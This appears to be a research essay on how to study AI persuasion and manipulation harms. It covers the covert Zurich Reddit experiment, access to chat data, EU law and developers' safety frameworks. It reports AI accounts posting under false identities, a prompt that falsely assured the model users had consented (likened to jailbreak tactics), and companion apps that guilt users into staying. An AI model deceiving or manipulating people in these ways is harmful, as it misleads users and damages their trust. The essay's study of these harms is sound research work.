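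Some of the accounts had invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had an AI model guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that replies could be tailored to them. In the prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. People who jailbreak chatbots use the same kind of false assurance.

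A poster can award a "delta" to a reply that changes or seriously challenges their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 AI comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The AI was three to six times more persuasive than human commenters, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

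Unlike most participants in persuasion experiments, these people had chosen the topic, cared about it and received no payment. But they had also asked to hear the other side, and a delta records only that someone said publicly, soon after reading a reply, that it had changed their view. That change may not last. The comparison with humans was not randomised, since human commenters replied to whatever they liked. And because some of the AI's replies included false life stories, the study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of lies about who was making them.

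The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable. They had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, argued that the experiment had still damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were debating with people.

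The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the project yielded important insights and carried minimal risks. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee planned stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

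The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving any members. But the people who wrote the original posts never saw the AI's replies, so such a test can't show whether the replies would have changed their minds.

In a better version of the Zurich experiment, researchers would ask members to opt in to several months in which some replies might come from an AI, without telling them which. The researchers would use no false identities and would ask about members' opinions again weeks later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* relied on this kind of general consent, though knowing that some replies might come from an AI may make people more guarded.

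### Getting hold of the conversations

Records of real conversations let researchers study harms without causing them. Some researchers ask users to donate their chats. ChatGPT users can download their chat history, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Moore and colleagues used donated logs in their study of 19 people with delusions. Other researchers built WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, by offering free access to a chatbot to people who agreed to have their chats recorded.

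Researchers can ask people who donate their chatbot transcripts about their health and friendships, and can follow them for years. But donors may delete the conversations that embarrass them most, and because donation is voluntary, someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to take part. The transcripts also contain private details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to have them shared, which is one reason Wardle and colleagues want common rules for handling transcripts.

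Partnerships with companies give researchers far more data. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated tools to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. Anthropic has opened some of its usage data to outside researchers, though they can't read the conversations. But companies decide whom to work with and which data to release, so researchers are less likely to get answers to questions that might embarrass the company.

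### What European law may open up

The EU's Digital Services Act can force very large online services to share data. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the act's strictest rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, give approved researchers access to internal data, and undergo a yearly independent audit. However, companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

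*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of research access. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as those to elections, children and mental well-being. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to public data, but this is little help in studying private conversations.

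Neither right applies to ChatGPT until January 2027, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use the Act to get its records. It is also unclear whether the Act will ever give them access to ordinary conversations. The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web, and *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service". According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for, where persuasion is more likely.

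Vermeulen and Lemoine point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The legal scholar Tobias Mast (2026) raises a more basic problem. He explains in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that lawmakers had in mind services that pass on other people's content, whereas a chatbot also produces its own. He still finds the classification defensible and expects other chatbots with search functions to follow. A companion app that never searches the web could not qualify on the same grounds, even though its users may be more attached to it.

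Even full access to the conversations would not show what users did next. Researchers could recruit people who agree to link their chats to their prescriptions, hospital visits or bank records. They could also ask for the results of tests in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of its chatbot. The Commission's data access rules list such tests among the things researchers may request. If a company had already tested a more flattering version on some users, researchers could compare the groups without exposing anyone to flattery themselves.

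### Who is missing from the studies

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues covers 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. All the participants came from the online panels Prolific, Lucid and Mechanical Turk, and all the persuasion was in writing. This gives a rough idea of whom persuasion research leaves out.

| Group or setting | Comparisons out of 12 | Evidence from other research |
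|---|---|---|
| Children | 0 | Mostly short studies of older children |
| People in a mental health crisis | 0 | Case reports, lawsuits and donated chat logs |
| Spoken conversation | 0 | The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab |
| More than a month of use | 0 | Eight weeks of covert persuasion; a year-long survey of Character.AI users |
| Languages other than English | Few, if any; most participants came from English-speaking countries | Experiments in Poland and Italy |

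Only one of the 12 comparisons measured behaviour, in a quiz. Another measured what people intended to do, and the other ten measured attitudes.

The count somewhat overstates the gaps. Hölbling and colleagues searched only for papers in English and accepted only studies that compared AI with humans. The second rule excludes trials of AI companionship, for example, which usually have no human persuader. Research since their search ended has also been more varied. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a data set from 770 adults, chosen to represent the Italian population, who talked to AI in four separate rounds.

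According to the review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), most studies of children and chatbots used short or single sessions, focused on North America and East Asia, and largely neglected children aged two to six. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how years of talking to a chatbot affect a child's development.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on the subject. Of these, 32 were general discussions of possible harms with no new data, and only seven were about psychosis. Many of the empirical studies tested a chatbot's answers to written descriptions of patients or looked for correlations between heavy use and symptoms. Diel and colleagues also write that earlier reviews mostly cover chatbots designed for mental health care, often with a clinician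 supervising, whereas reports of serious harm mostly involve people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that researchers have documented users in some groups who depend on companion chatbots or replace human contact with them. But researchers have not yet measured how often chatbots cause either problem in the general population.

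Each group needs a different kind of study. Researchers could repeat existing experiments in other languages at modest cost, and Akbulut and colleagues have published their materials for others to use. For children, a trial could compare a chatbot that presents itself as a friend with one that reminds the child it is a machine, provided parents consent and the child can stop at any time.

Hospitals could ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use, and ask similar people who are well the same questions. The questions, or better still the chat logs, would have to cover the months before the first symptoms, because people may use chatbots more once they are ill. Such a study could show whether heavy use is more common among people who later become ill. It would give weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but would need far fewer people to study a rare illness.

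### What the law counts as harmful

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they also meet several other conditions. Experiments cover some of the ban's conditions much better than others.

| Condition in Article 5 | What experiments measure |
|---|---|
| The system uses a banned kind of technique | How often a chatbot uses tactics such as false urgency |
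| It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening people's ability to make an informed decision | Occasionally, whether people noticed the influence or argued back |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | The difference from a control group, mostly in opinions or small choices |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost nothing |

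A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

The Act therefore concentrates on outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues also count process harm, partly because a model's behaviour is the main thing developers can reliably test before release.

A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is using a manipulative technique, but if she only stays for another five messages, it is hard to call the harm significant. The covert arguments for and against basic income probably wouldn't count as significantly harmful either, since they barely changed anyone's opinion. The case for significant harm would be much stronger if the companion app kept a suicidal user from calling his sister.

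Regulators do not have to wait until somebody is hurt, because harm that is "reasonably likely" is enough. Researchers could help them estimate it in two steps:

rate of serious harm = share of users whose decision changes × chance that the changed decision causes serious harm

Suppose slanted advice leads 2% of patients to stop taking a blood pressure medicine, and 5% of those have a stroke as a result. The advice then causes one stroke for every 1,000 patients who receive it. Medical research can provide the 5% figure. The 2% figure is harder to estimate, because hypothetical choices in an experiment may not match what patients do with their own pills. A trial that randomly assigns some real patients to a safer chatbot would give a better estimate.

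### What developers agree to track

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On manipulation, the code focuses mainly on cases involving large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, because these could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. It also mentions long conversations and influence that people can't detect. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

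Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the warning level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. The company concluded, based partly on experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. It is hard to know what experimental result would have shown that it had, because no one has worked out how many extra petition signatures in an experiment correspond to severe harm in a country.

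OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it along with risks such as cyberattacks, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The revised framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decided to address persuasion instead through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

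There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to address persuasion through rules of conduct instead of its 2025 framework, because researchers have found little political persuasion by AI outside survey experiments. But rules of conduct do not commit a company to measure a new model's effects on people before releasing it. If OpenAI built a model twice as persuasive as the last one, the 2025 framework would not require it to delay the release for that reason.

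All three documents were written with catastrophes or large-scale manipulation in mind. A chatbot that left ten million people slightly lonelier would probably not trigger any of them, because the damage would be gradual and would involve no election or high-stakes decision. To detect that damage, a developer would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and follow them for months. The developer would also have to decide in advance how large an increase in loneliness would lead it to change the product.
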